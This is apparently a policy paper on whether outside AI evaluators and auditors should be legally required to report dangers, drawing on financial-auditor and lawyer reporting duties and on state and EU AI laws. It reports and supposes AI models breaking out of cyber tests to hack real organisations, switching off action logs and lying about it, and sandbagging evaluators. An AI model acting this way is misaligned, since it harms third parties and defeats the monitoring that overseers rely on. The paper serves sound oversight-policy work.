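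PCAOB inspectors already read audit files, so they could test whether the threat of a report works by counting how often auditors told an audit committee about a likely illegal act and recording what the company did next. If the threat works, the files should contain many such warnings, and most of the companies should have corrected their accounts soon afterwards. Few warnings at companies later found to have broken the law would suggest that auditors missed violations or avoided concluding that they had found one.

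The SEC's own explanation, the high threshold, is certainly part of the answer, as the comparison with Britain suggests. The same audit files would help distinguish this explanation from the profession's. If a violation continued after the auditor's warning but was too small to affect the accounts materially, it went unreported because of the threshold. If a violation stopped after the warning, the pressure on the board may have worked.

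The reporting threshold for lawyers explains the absence of prosecutions better than it explains any absence of reports, because a cautious lawyer can report on much weaker evidence than the SEC would need to prove a breach, and many may do so.

The number of reports may also be low because section 10A leaves a gap that lets auditors avoid the duty by resigning early. A researcher could use companies' public filings to list the auditors who resigned within, say, two years before their client corrected its accounts or faced fraud charges. Since section 10A reports are confidential, only the SEC or GAO could then check how many of those auditors had reported. If many had resigned without reporting, that would suggest auditors were leaving early to avoid the duty. GAO came close to this check in 2000 with its seven doubtful cases, but it has not published a similar review since 2003.

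Dependence on fees should discourage both auditors and outside lawyers from reporting. The finding that auditors lose clients they expose is direct evidence that reporting costs them fees, but it does not show how many stayed silent for that reason. A test would compare how often auditors report similar violations at clients that supply different shares of their fees. If Tarnbrook supplies 30 per cent of the fees at one audit office and a similar company supplies 1 per cent at another, the second office should be more likely to report. The comparison would need to allow for the possibility that more valuable clients have better boards, which would also reduce reports.

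Fear of retaliation probably matters more for in-house lawyers and junior staff than for audit firms, which decide as a firm whether to report. The February 2018 ruling in *Digital Realty* offers a way to measure the effect of this fear. Federal appeals courts in New York and San Francisco had held that the Dodd-Frank Act protected employees who reported only internally, while the appeals court covering Texas had held that it did not. The ruling therefore removed this protection in New York and California and left the law in Texas unchanged. If fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, internal reports should then have fallen in New York and California relative to Texas. Many companies record complaints to their internal hotlines, and these records could be used to test this, though they may not include lawyers' reports.

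Privilege could conceal breaches of Part 205 from the SEC. To prove that a lawyer ignored evidence, the agency must show what the lawyer knew, and much of the proof may be in conversations protected by the company's privilege. Auditors have no such privilege, and the SEC brought seven cases against them in about the first seven years of section 10A, compared with none against lawyers in more than twenty years of Part 205. But privilege is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because companies under investigation sometimes waive it to get credit for cooperating, and the SEC obtained detailed evidence of legal advice in Isselmann's case.

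Bankruptcies would be a good place to look. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that a bankrupt company's trustee controls its attorney-client privilege and can waive it, so lawyers' advice can come out even if the former managers object. Court-appointed examiners also sometimes investigate what the advisers did. Lowenfels and colleagues describe one such investigation at Spiegel, a retailer that delayed filing its annual report for 2001 for almost a year because the report would have revealed its auditors' doubts about its survival. The examiner found that Spiegel's Chicago lawyers and its auditors had recommended filing but did little to press the point, while another law firm, which advised the executives in Germany who made the decision, did not support the recommendation. He used Part 205 as a standard for judging the lawyers, although it was not yet in force.

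A study of similar investigations since August 2003 could count how many lawyers had evidence of a material violation and how many of those told the directors. If most of them did, the duty may be working without enforcement; otherwise, privilege has probably been hiding breaches at solvent companies too. The study would overstate how often lawyers stay silent, since it would cover bankrupt companies, some of which failed because nobody stopped the fraud.

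The SEC's caution is also a plausible reason for the absence of Part 205 cases. Prezioso said that the agency should not second-guess lawyers on close questions. He also said that his office, rather than the enforcement division, investigated lawyers' professional misconduct, so that lawyers would not fear retaliation for defending clients vigorously. A lawyer who took part in a fraud can be charged with the fraud itself, so Part 205 is needed only for a lawyer who took no part but knew of evidence and did nothing. That lawyer is the least appealing defendant and the hardest to win a case against. GAO could ask the SEC how many Part 205 inquiries it has opened since 2003 and why it closed each one. If staff usually gave up because they couldn't obtain the lawyer's communications, privilege is the obstacle. If they had the evidence but charged something else or nothing at all, the agency has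 chosen not to use the rule.

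## What AI evaluators and auditors must report today

Illinois, California and New York have passed AI safety laws that require developers, the companies that train and release models, to report serious incidents to the state. None of these laws puts a duty like the one in section 10A on the outsiders who test a model or check the developer's safety practices. Contracts mostly determine what those outsiders may tell anyone else.

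### Who tests and who audits

An AI evaluator tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour, for example by measuring how well it can break into computer systems. METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the Tel Aviv security firm Irregular are private evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work as part of the government.

An AI auditor checks a developer's safety practices and claims against a law or standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that such audits need "deep, secure access" to information the developer does not publish. They propose four levels of assurance and say the best current practice reaches only the lowest. Several of them work for evaluators that could gain from more auditing, but they are probably right that thorough audits are rare, since no American state requires one before 2028.

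An evaluator might find that a model can write working malware. An auditor might find that the developer had promised to restrict any such model but released this one anyway. The auditor's finding resembles a financial auditor's because there is a rule to compare the developer's conduct with. The evaluator may have found a serious danger even though no one broke a rule, and in that case a duty to report illegal acts would not cover the finding.

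Some organisations do both kinds of work. METR mostly tests models, but in July 2026 it was discussing a review of Anthropic's account of some security incidents, which is closer to an audit.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, expects outside assessments to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a developer's expertise. Assessments done for these purposes help a developer judge its own model. A lawyer's advice also serves the client, but Congress still gave lawyers a duty to report wrongdoing up the chain of command within the client company.

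### The Illinois audit

Illinois comes closest to giving AI auditors a role like a financial auditor's. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The Act's strictest rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From 1 January 2028, these developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with section 10, which contains these rules.

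The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must produce a signed report covering whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, and the developer's internal controls.

In a hypothetical case, a developer called Larkmoor AI promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons before its staff use the model. On 1 March 2028, the auditor discovers that Larkmoor skipped this test for its newest model. The auditor delivers its report on 28 April. Larkmoor then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If Larkmoor uses all 30 days, the state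 learns of the skipped test on 28 May, 88 days after the auditor discovered it.

Section 10 does not require the auditor to tell the state anything before or after the report. It sets no deadline for telling Larkmoor's board and gives the auditor no further duty if Larkmoor ignores the report. A financial auditor in the same position would have to go to the full board and make sure the SEC found out.

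Larkmoor also chooses the redactions. It may remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act lets them see it only "with redactions". Another provision excludes unredacted copies held by officials from public records, so legislators apparently expected the state to obtain some, though the Act doesn't explain how.

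A large developer that fails to commission an audit or publish the report can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act has no penalty for the auditor. If Larkmoor's auditor left the skipped test out of its report, the state would have to rely on another law, such as fraud law.

### When the 72-hour duty applies

All developers of covered models, whatever their revenue, must report a "critical safety incident" to the agency and the attorney general within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A warning from an evaluator can start the developer's 72-hour period, but the evaluator has no deadline.

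The Act counts these events as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or changes or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The Act defines such a risk by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
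- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The clause on deception is the only one that applies before anyone has been hurt. It describes behaviour that evaluators look for, but it covers only deception "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

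Suppose an evaluator gives Larkmoor's model a task that is easier to finish if the model switches off the log of its actions. The model switches off the log and then denies it. Larkmoor has nothing to report, because the evaluator designed the test to elicit deception. If the model did the same while writing software for Larkmoor's engineers, Larkmoor might have to report it within 72 hours.

The exclusion has a sensible purpose, because without it developers would have to report every test that provoked deception and might commission fewer tests. But it also removes the most direct legal way for an evaluator's warning to reach the state quickly. The state might still learn of the result when Larkmoor releases the model, since large developers must then publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, but Larkmoor writes those summaries itself.

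The exclusion probably does not cover deception that a test was not designed to elicit, such as the model switching off its log during an ordinary programming test. However, deception counts only if the model deceives its developer. Deliberately performing badly to mislead an outside evaluator, which researchers call sandbagging, might not count unless the evaluator's test is part of the developer's own monitoring.

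### Whether outsiders may report

The Act's whistleblower section protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state or federal authorities about a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It also may not make contracts that prevent such disclosures.

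This definition does not specify whose employee the person must be. An outside evaluator's employee could argue that she meets it because she is responsible for assessing these risks, and that Larkmoor's contract with her firm therefore cannot silence her. An auditor's employee would have a weaker argument, because the audit concerns compliance, not risk itself. But the rest of the section is written as if covered employees work for the developer. It requires developers to post notices in their own workplaces and set up an internal process for anonymous complaints. A court would therefore probably exclude outsiders, and an evaluator would be unwise to rely on this argument.

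The state must also create a way for "a member of the public" to report a critical safety incident, and nothing in the Act stops an evaluator or auditor from using it. Officials must review reports from developers, but they can choose whether to review reports from the public. The Act also lets developers impose confidentiality requirements on auditors and makes no exception for warning the state. Larkmoor's auditor could therefore break its contract by reporting the skipped test, which also falls outside the public reporting route because it is not a critical safety incident.

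California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have dealt with part of this problem by defining employees to include contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of the most powerful models. The legislators who wrote the later laws could have used that definition but adopted a narrower one.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has almost the same list of critical safety incidents as Illinois's law, including the exclusion for evaluations. It also protects covered employees but does not require an audit. Developers need only explain how they use outside evaluators and how far those evaluators took part in assessing a new model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to report incidents but does not require an outside audit.

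Developers can choose to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories normally have to let independent evaluators test their most powerful models. The developers then send the EU's AI Office a report on each of these models, including any available reports from the evaluators. The regulator can therefore see an evaluator's findings before the public does, but it gets them from the developer.

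| | Outside audit or evaluation | Who reports incidents, and how fast | Must the outsider alert the authorities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual audit of large developers from 2028 | Developer, within 72 hours | No |
| California, SB 53 | Not required, but large developers must disclose their use of evaluators | Developer, within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not required | Developer, within 72 hours | No |
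| EU code of practice | Independent evaluation, with exceptions | Developer, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No |

The EU code also protects evaluators who study models already on the market. A signatory may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings if they follow its disclosure guidelines, which cannot normally delay publication for more than 30 business days. The EU's whistleblower directive protects people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. An evaluator's employee who works in Paris may therefore be safer reporting a developer than one who works in Chicago, but neither is required to report.

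Two California bills dealt with outside evaluators more directly. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. These bodies would have had to withdraw certification from models that fell short and report to the attorney general and the legislature every year. That is a duty to report out, but a yearly report of mostly aggregated results would be a slow way to warn anyone about a particular model. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct to it, but its reporting provisions did not cover auditors' findings about developers.

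On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, the Associated Press reported. The auditor could report to the board committee, as a financial auditor does to an audit committee. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it gives auditors no legal duty to report and no protection if they do.

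### What the contracts allow

Evaluators need access to a model before release to find dangers in time, and developers attach conditions to that access. Brundage and colleagues observe that these contracts are custom-written, that the public rarely sees their terms, and that developers can strongly influence what evaluators publish and when.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is an exception because it quotes from the company's agreements with evaluators. Evaluators must keep their own work product and almost everything they learn from OpenAI confidential, including the outputs of unreleased models. They may use their results in research, but must submit them to OpenAI and get written approval "prior to any publication or disclosure". OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and lists reports by METR, Apollo Research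 and Irregular that came out after such a review.

These terms don't seem designed to hide bad results. OpenAI states that it never makes payment depend on an evaluation's findings, and some evaluators decline payment. A review can also catch mistakes or prevent the publication of instructions for an attack. But the quoted terms do not limit OpenAI's reasons for refusing approval. The public cannot see the reports it refused, if there were any, so the published ones show only that OpenAI approves some reports.

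One of the quoted passages allows disclosures "required by law or court order". The evaluator must try to limit such a disclosure and get confidential treatment for it, and must let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception gives evaluators little protection today because no law requires them to report. An evaluator who warned a regulator about an unreleased model would apparently break the contract unless the law required the warning. The other passages do not contain the exception and appear to come from different agreements, so some evaluators may not have it.

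Federal trade-secrets law may help an evaluator who breaks the contract. It protects individuals who reveal a secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. This could help an auditor who discovers that a developer has not followed its own framework, which will be illegal in Illinois. It would not help much if a model is dangerous but no one has broken the law, and it might not prevent a claim for breach of contract.

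Evaluators have tried to get better terms through AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It sets minimum conditions for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. If most respected evaluators insisted on it, developers would find it harder to choose one that accepted weaker conditions. But it binds only organisations that adopt it. As a private standard, it can't require anyone to alert a regulator, and it can't release anyone from a contract they have already signed.

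In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also called for an industry-wide slowdown, which Altman endorsed, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*. Embedded evaluators should learn of problems sooner than a firm that gets a model for a few days before release. They would also see more confidential material, so developers might want stricter limits on what these evaluators disclose. The pledges will help regulators only if the evaluators are free to speak to them.

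### The tests involving Irregular

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI models from four developers gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests involving Irregular. The models' task was to attack invented companies in a simulation. The developers and Irregular understood the set-up differently or made mistakes in it, so the models could reach the internet and, in a few runs, attacked real targets.

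Anthropic discovered its incidents before Irregular did, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed a separate incident in which its models had broken out of a test and into the AI platform Hugging Face. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and it found six in which its models had got into the systems of three organisations. The earliest dated from April. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the internet access, and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

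| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| 23–24 July | Anthropic begins its search and finds the three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three organisations, one of which it cannot reach |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular has notified all the developers concerned, by its own account |
| 30 July | Anthropic tells the public |
| 4 August | OpenAI tells the public |
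| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident after a news report |
| 18 September | Google confirms its incidents after a news report |

Irregular told its customers quickly once it knew about the problem. It notified OpenAI on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026), two days after Anthropic had notified Irregular. Meta told CBS News that it had also learned of its incident from Irregular (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). Nobody knew about the problem between April and late July, so a duty to report known dangers would not have helped then. A duty to look for dangers might have, since Anthropic found its incidents within two days of starting to search.

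The public had to wait much longer for some of the news. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spoke only after The Information had reported the breach. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. Google's tests took place in May. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all relevant developers in late July, so Google knew for at least seven weeks before it confirmed the incidents in response to the Wall Street Journal. However, Google said that it had made sure the three organisations knew, and a spokesperson told reporters that it had notified authorities.

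Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, names no customers and explains that the company waited for "public comments from all relevant customers". But Google had not yet commented, and Irregular presumably knew about Google's incidents by then, since it later said it had notified all the developers in July. The explanation was therefore at best incomplete. It also suggests that an evaluator will let its customers decide when the public hears about a problem. OpenAI's published terms would explain such caution, but Irregular's contracts are not public, so it may have stayed silent by choice.

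Irregular also attributed the issue to a single evaluation scenario and called the developers' disclosures "not materially separate incidents". This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different scenario for each of its three incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist quoted in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate. He is right, and the distinction would matter under a reporting duty, because an evaluator that could treat several intrusions as one might report only one.

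Even after Google's confirmation, important facts were not public:

- **The number of organisations affected.** The developers' accounts add up to eight breaches, three each by Anthropic's and Google's models and one each by OpenAI's and Meta's. Irregular says that different models attacked the same site, so there may have been fewer than eight victims.
- **The exact dates on which Irregular told Meta and Google.** "Late July" could mean before or after Anthropic's public disclosure.
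- **What Irregular's contracts permitted.** They might have let it warn victims or authorities without a customer's consent, or forbidden it to do so.

Irregular's post says that it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", although The Record reported in August that Irregular had not said whether they had been. OpenAI also reported that affected third parties had been told. Neither company specified who gave the notices or when. The Record also pointed out that neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether they had told regulators. Google, one of those customers, answered that question in a September statement.

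UK AISI had a similar problem in its own tests that July and disclosed more about it. Its security monitoring detected unusual activity on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. Models from OpenAI and another developer had gone beyond the limits of the test in 19 events, two of which involved OpenAI's model. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, so it was slower than Irregular to inform the company. But its public report, as The Record describes it, named the models, counted the incidents and gave detection times, and UK AISI committed to an independent review. As a public body, UK AISI does not depend on developers' fees, which may have made disclosure easier. It also had less to disclose, because its investigation found no harm.

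The state AI laws would probably not have required anyone to report the breaches involving Irregular. On the published facts, nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models were not trying to deceive their developers. The incidents therefore fall outside Illinois's definition and California's similar one, which was already in force. The EU code is broader because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches, though a signatory could dispute whether these were serious enough. Laws on data protection or computer misuse may also apply, whether or not an evaluator found the problem.

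Irregular's record is only limited evidence of how an evaluator would treat a developer's wrongdoing, because the incidents arose partly from Irregular's own tests. A lawyer or auditor who reports a client's fraud is usually reporting what someone else did. Irregular was reporting a failure that could lose it customers and lead the victims to bring claims against it, so it had reasons to say little apart from any loyalty to developers.

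## Whether a reporting duty could bind AI evaluators and auditors

Irregular warned its customers soon after it learned about the breaches, but no AI safety law required it to warn anyone else. The argument for giving evaluators and auditors a duty to report has four premises:

- Evaluators see dangers that regulators and the public cannot see.
- Developers have reasons to put off dealing with those dangers.
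- Evaluators who depend on developers for access and fees have reasons to stay silent.
- A legal duty would get more warnings to people who can act on them, at an acceptable cost.

### How much evaluators see

Evaluators see more of an unreleased model than the public does, but much less than a financial auditor sees of a company's books. Brundage and colleagues credit tests by UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. Nobody without access to the models could have found these problems. But private evaluators usually get at most a few weeks to send the model questions and read its answers, and they rarely see its training data or internal workings. The model may be capable of worse behaviour than they observe.

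Developers may also discover a danger first, as Anthropic did with the breaches in Irregular's tests, so a duty on evaluators can't replace developers' own duty to report incidents. The evaluators' duty would help most when an evaluator finds something the developer has missed or decided to ignore.

### Why developers delay and evaluators stay silent

Developers compete on speed, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or approve a model early so that the company can meet a release date. This pressure gives developers a reason to delay disclosure, but they do not always do so. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach even though, according to the legal research institute LawAI, it might have had no legal duty to. Google, by contrast, took at least seven weeks to confirm its own incidents. A reporting duty matters mainly for developers that would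 not disclose incidents voluntarily.

Evaluators need a developer's goodwill to test its next model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that this puts "implicit pressure" on them to avoid unwelcome findings. Evaluators also have few possible clients. In other fields, relying on one client for 10 or 15 per cent of fees can count as a threat to an auditor's independence. An evaluator with five developers as clients, all paying the same amount, would get 20 per cent of its fees from each.

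Most of the evidence that people who depend on a company keep quiet about its problems comes from outside AI evaluation. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the American aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify aircraft on its behalf. Brundage and colleagues cite internal surveys in which 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared consequences for reporting safety concerns. Boeing could dismiss these employees, so they depended on the company more than an outside evaluator depends on a developer. A confidential survey of AI evaluators would be cheap and would directly test whether dependence keeps them silent.

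Contracts also stop evaluators from reporting, but a law permitting them to report could fix that. The case for a duty is that evaluators depend on their clients. If a client objected, an evaluator with a duty could answer that the law requires the report, as lawyers and auditors can.

The least certain premise is that a duty would bring useful warnings with acceptable drawbacks. The small number of section 10A reports is not enough to determine whether the auditors' duty works, and a warning about an AI model prevents harm only if the recipient understands it and can act on it in time. The value of a duty therefore depends heavily on its details.

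### One finding under five rules

Suppose Larkmoor AI plans to release a new model on Thursday 25 May 2028. Customers will use it to run computer systems and will rely on a log of its actions to catch mistakes. Larkmoor hires Penhale, a fictional evaluator, to test whether the model hides what it does.

- **Monday 1 May:** Penhale gives the model 200 tasks that are easier to finish with the log switched off. In 14 of them, the model switches off the log and later claims that the log is complete.
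- **Thursday 4 May:** Penhale repeats the test with different logging software, in case the first program was faulty. The model hides its actions in 12 of 200 tasks.
- **Friday 5 May:** Penhale tells Larkmoor's head of safety.
- **Wednesday 10 May:** Larkmoor replies that its own staff ran the test 20 times and saw nothing wrong, and that it will release the model as planned.

Under current Illinois law, nobody has to tell the state about the test result. Penhale designed the test to elicit deception, so the result is not a critical safety incident. Penhale's contract also forbids it to warn officials. Larkmoor's safety framework contains no promise about this behaviour, so the release does not break any rule an auditor could check. The state learns about the problem on 25 May if Larkmoor describes it clearly in the summary it publishes with the model.

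A literal copy of Part 205 would change nothing, because Larkmoor is not breaking the law. Even if legislators replaced "material violation" with "serious danger", Penhale would have no duty to report if a prudent and competent evaluator could reasonably think the danger unlikely. Evaluators have few agreed methods or pass marks, so one could probably call the result harmless. Any report from Penhale would go to a committee of Larkmoor's directors on 12 May. The directors could hire another evaluator to argue that the test was unrealistic, and that argument could end Penhale's duty just as a colourable defence ends a lawyer's.

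Noisy withdrawal would alert the state. If the directors refuse on Friday 19 May to act, Penhale resigns on Monday 22 May and notifies the state by the next day, without describing the test. Penhale also disaffirms anything in Larkmoor's documents that relies on its work. But evaluators often work for only a few weeks, so Penhale may have already finished and have nothing to resign from. If it is still working, its resignation removes the outsider who knows most about the problem. Disaffirming is more useful, since developers often mention outside tests in the documents they publish with a model.

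A duty like section 10A would give the state the facts, but very late. After the directors refuse, Penhale sends a formal report to the full board on 22 May. Larkmoor has until the end of 23 May to notify the state and give Penhale a copy of the notice. If it doesn't, Penhale sends the state its report on 24 May, the day before the release. Financial auditors have more power because a company needs their opinion for its annual report, whereas Larkmoor can release its model without Penhale's approval.

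The British suspicion rule leads to the earliest report. After the first test, Penhale surely thinks there is a more than fanciful possibility of danger, so it reports on 2 May, before it has ruled out faulty software. It must then not tell Larkmoor about the report if doing so could prejudice an investigation. Secrecy makes sense when a launderer might move the money, but here Larkmoor has to fix the model, and Penhale needs Larkmoor's help to find out why the model hides its actions.

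| Rule | When the state learns | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Present Illinois law | 25 May | Whatever Larkmoor puts in its public summary |
| Modelled on Part 205 | 25 May | The same |
| Modelled on noisy withdrawal | 23 May | That Penhale has resigned, and which statements it no longer supports |
| Modelled on section 10A | 23 May from Larkmoor, or 24 May from Penhale | Penhale's conclusions |
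| Modelled on the British suspicion rule | 2 May | One unconfirmed test result |

### Who would have the duty

A workable duty would bind any outside organisation that tests or audits a model using access the public doesn't have. It would apply to unpaid evaluators too, because they also depend on the developer for access. It would not cover academics who test a product already on sale, since they can usually publish what they find.

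The duty should fall on the organisation rather than on each employee, as it does on audit firms under section 10A, so that it still applies when the work is divided among individuals. Work may also be divided among subcontractors. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, and the law could require subcontractors to pass their findings to that auditor.

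Evaluators could still avoid finding anything by agreeing to a very narrow test. No evaluator could meet a duty to search for every possible danger in three weeks, but the law could require evaluators to record what they asked to examine and what the developer refused. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do.

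### What would start the duty

Because dangerous behaviour often breaks no law, the duty needs a trigger based on the behaviour itself. A short list of behaviours would be easier to apply than a general phrase such as "serious danger". The list might include hiding actions from the people overseeing the model, breaking out of a test environment, gaining unauthorised access to other systems, and giving substantial help with weapons capable of mass casualties. An evaluator who found any of these would have to tell the developer, but would report outside the company only if the developer's plans left a real possibility of severe harm.

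The list must include behaviour during tests. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, excludes deception that a test was designed to elicit, as Illinois does. This exclusion spares developers needless reports, but it makes no sense for an evaluator whose client has seen the result and is going ahead anyway.

A reportable AI incident will be hard to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, writes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. Khan expects a similar dispute over AI incidents. A list of reportable incidents would reduce the problem but would date quickly, so a regulator would need the power to add to it.

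### How strong the evidence must be

The right threshold for reporting depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *C* be the harm done by a needless report and *B* the harm that a justified report would prevent. Reporting is worthwhile if the chance of a real danger exceeds *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*).

Suppose a needless report costs $1 million in staff time and delay, and the danger, if real, would do $99 million of damage. If a report always prevented the damage, it would be worth making whenever the chance of the danger being real was above 1 per cent. If the regulator prevented the damage only one time in ten, *B* would be $9.9 million and the threshold would rise to about 9 per cent. An ineffective regulator should therefore receive fewer reports, though both thresholds are far below "more likely than not".

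But evaluators can't put a reliable probability on a model causing severe harm, so a rule that set a percentage would mostly lead to arguments about the percentage. It is easier to check whether a result recurs. Penhale could be required to tell Larkmoor about a result once it had repeated the test, seen the same result and ruled out obvious faults. To report outside the company, Penhale would also need a reasonable belief that severe harm was a real possibility and that Larkmoor had not dealt with that risk in its response.

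Larkmoor's answer of 20 clean runs is weak, because a model that hides its actions in 7 per cent of tasks has about a 23 per cent chance of behaving properly in 20 tasks in a row (0.93²⁰). A better answer would be evidence that Larkmoor had moved the log somewhere the model could not reach and that Penhale's test no longer produced the behaviour. Brundage and colleagues want developers to have a chance to correct factual errors before auditors reach their final conclusions. Penhale should therefore attach Larkmoor's reply to any report, along with Penhale's own methods and doubts.

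### Who hears the warning, and when

Penhale's testers would report a danger to their lead evaluator, who would report it to a named senior officer at Larkmoor. If that officer didn't deal with it, the warning would go to the board, preferably to a committee of directors who do not work for the company.

An internal audit department could help an evaluator's warning reach the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that such departments are standard in listed companies and report directly to the board. It also relays a concern that internal auditors may find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founder. The directors could also lack independence. If the chief executive controls the board, telling the board achieves little, so the evaluator should be able to skip any step that would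 clearly be futile.

The deadline should depend on the release date, because a deadline that starts only after the board has refused can expire too late. The law could require evaluators to make any outside report at least ten business days before release. Penhale would then have until 11 May, one day after Larkmoor's reply, and would tell the directors and the regulator at the same time. An evaluator that discovered a danger after the deadline, or while the developer's staff were already using the model, would have to report it at once. Developers would have to tell evaluators the planned release date and any change to it.

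CAISI is the most obvious recipient in the United States because it already tests unreleased models. But developers currently cooperate with it voluntarily, so it depends on their goodwill. Congress would have to give it a legal right to the information it needs to check a warning. CAISI would also need enough experts to read the reports quickly, and it competes with AI companies to hire them. A state emergency agency might know how to respond to a disaster but be unable to judge whether Penhale's test was sound.

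The report could be dangerous if it leaked. Penhale could send a short notice naming the model, the type of behaviour and the release date, and let officials read the technical details in a secure room or on an isolated computer. The law would also have to exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests, as the SEC's rules do for section 10A reports.

### Confidentiality, protection and penalties

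A statute should override any contract that forbids a required report or makes it depend on the developer's approval. Some of OpenAI's evaluators would not need the override, because their contracts already allow legally required disclosures. The override should cover reports to the regulator but not publication, which could expose trade secrets to competitors.

Evaluators would also need protection from lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems if a developer can sue them over an honest finding that hurts its share price. They propose safe harbours, which would legally protect good-faith testing by evaluators who follow established practices and handle sensitive information responsibly. The safe harbours would also stop developers from suspending these evaluators' accounts. Developers could promise much of this by contract before any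 legislature acts.

The protection should cover the report but not the quality of the testing. Penhale should not have to pay Larkmoor if its good-faith report delays a release, but it should remain liable if its careless testing misses an obvious danger. Section 10A makes the same distinction for auditors. Brundage and colleagues also warn against a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm.

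Retaliation is harder to prevent, because Larkmoor can hire someone else next time and say Penhale was too slow. A regulator could choose some of the evaluators and pay them from fees it collects from developers. Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers, regulators or an industry levy, but recommend only further research because there is little evidence on which works best. Individual testers would also need ordinary whistleblower protection, under a definition of employee that includes contractors' staff.

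Penalties for silence should be heavy enough to deter it but shouldn't bankrupt a small evaluator for an honest mistake. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the least demanding kind of AI audit costs between $300,000 and $600,000. A fine of $1 million, which Illinois can impose on a large developer for a first violation, would exceed the evaluator's whole fee for such an audit. Suspension from future work would be a better main penalty, with fines for evaluators that knowingly hide a danger. The threat of prison would encourage evaluators to report everything, as it seems to have done with British banks.

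### Developers may stop inviting evaluators

The most serious objection is that developers can avoid the duty by not hiring evaluators, since much outside testing of AI is voluntary. If inviting Penhale creates a risk that officials will hear about a problem two weeks before release, Larkmoor may test the model itself, and everyone would then know less about the model than they would without the duty.

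Much of this objection would not apply if evaluation were compulsory. Legislators could first impose a duty on those who conduct the Illinois audits and the evaluations under the EU's code of practice, while only permitting voluntary evaluators to report and protecting those who do. The duty would not cover many of the people most likely to find a dangerous model before its release, but developers would have less reason to exclude them. Legislators could extend the duty when they made pre-release testing compulsory.

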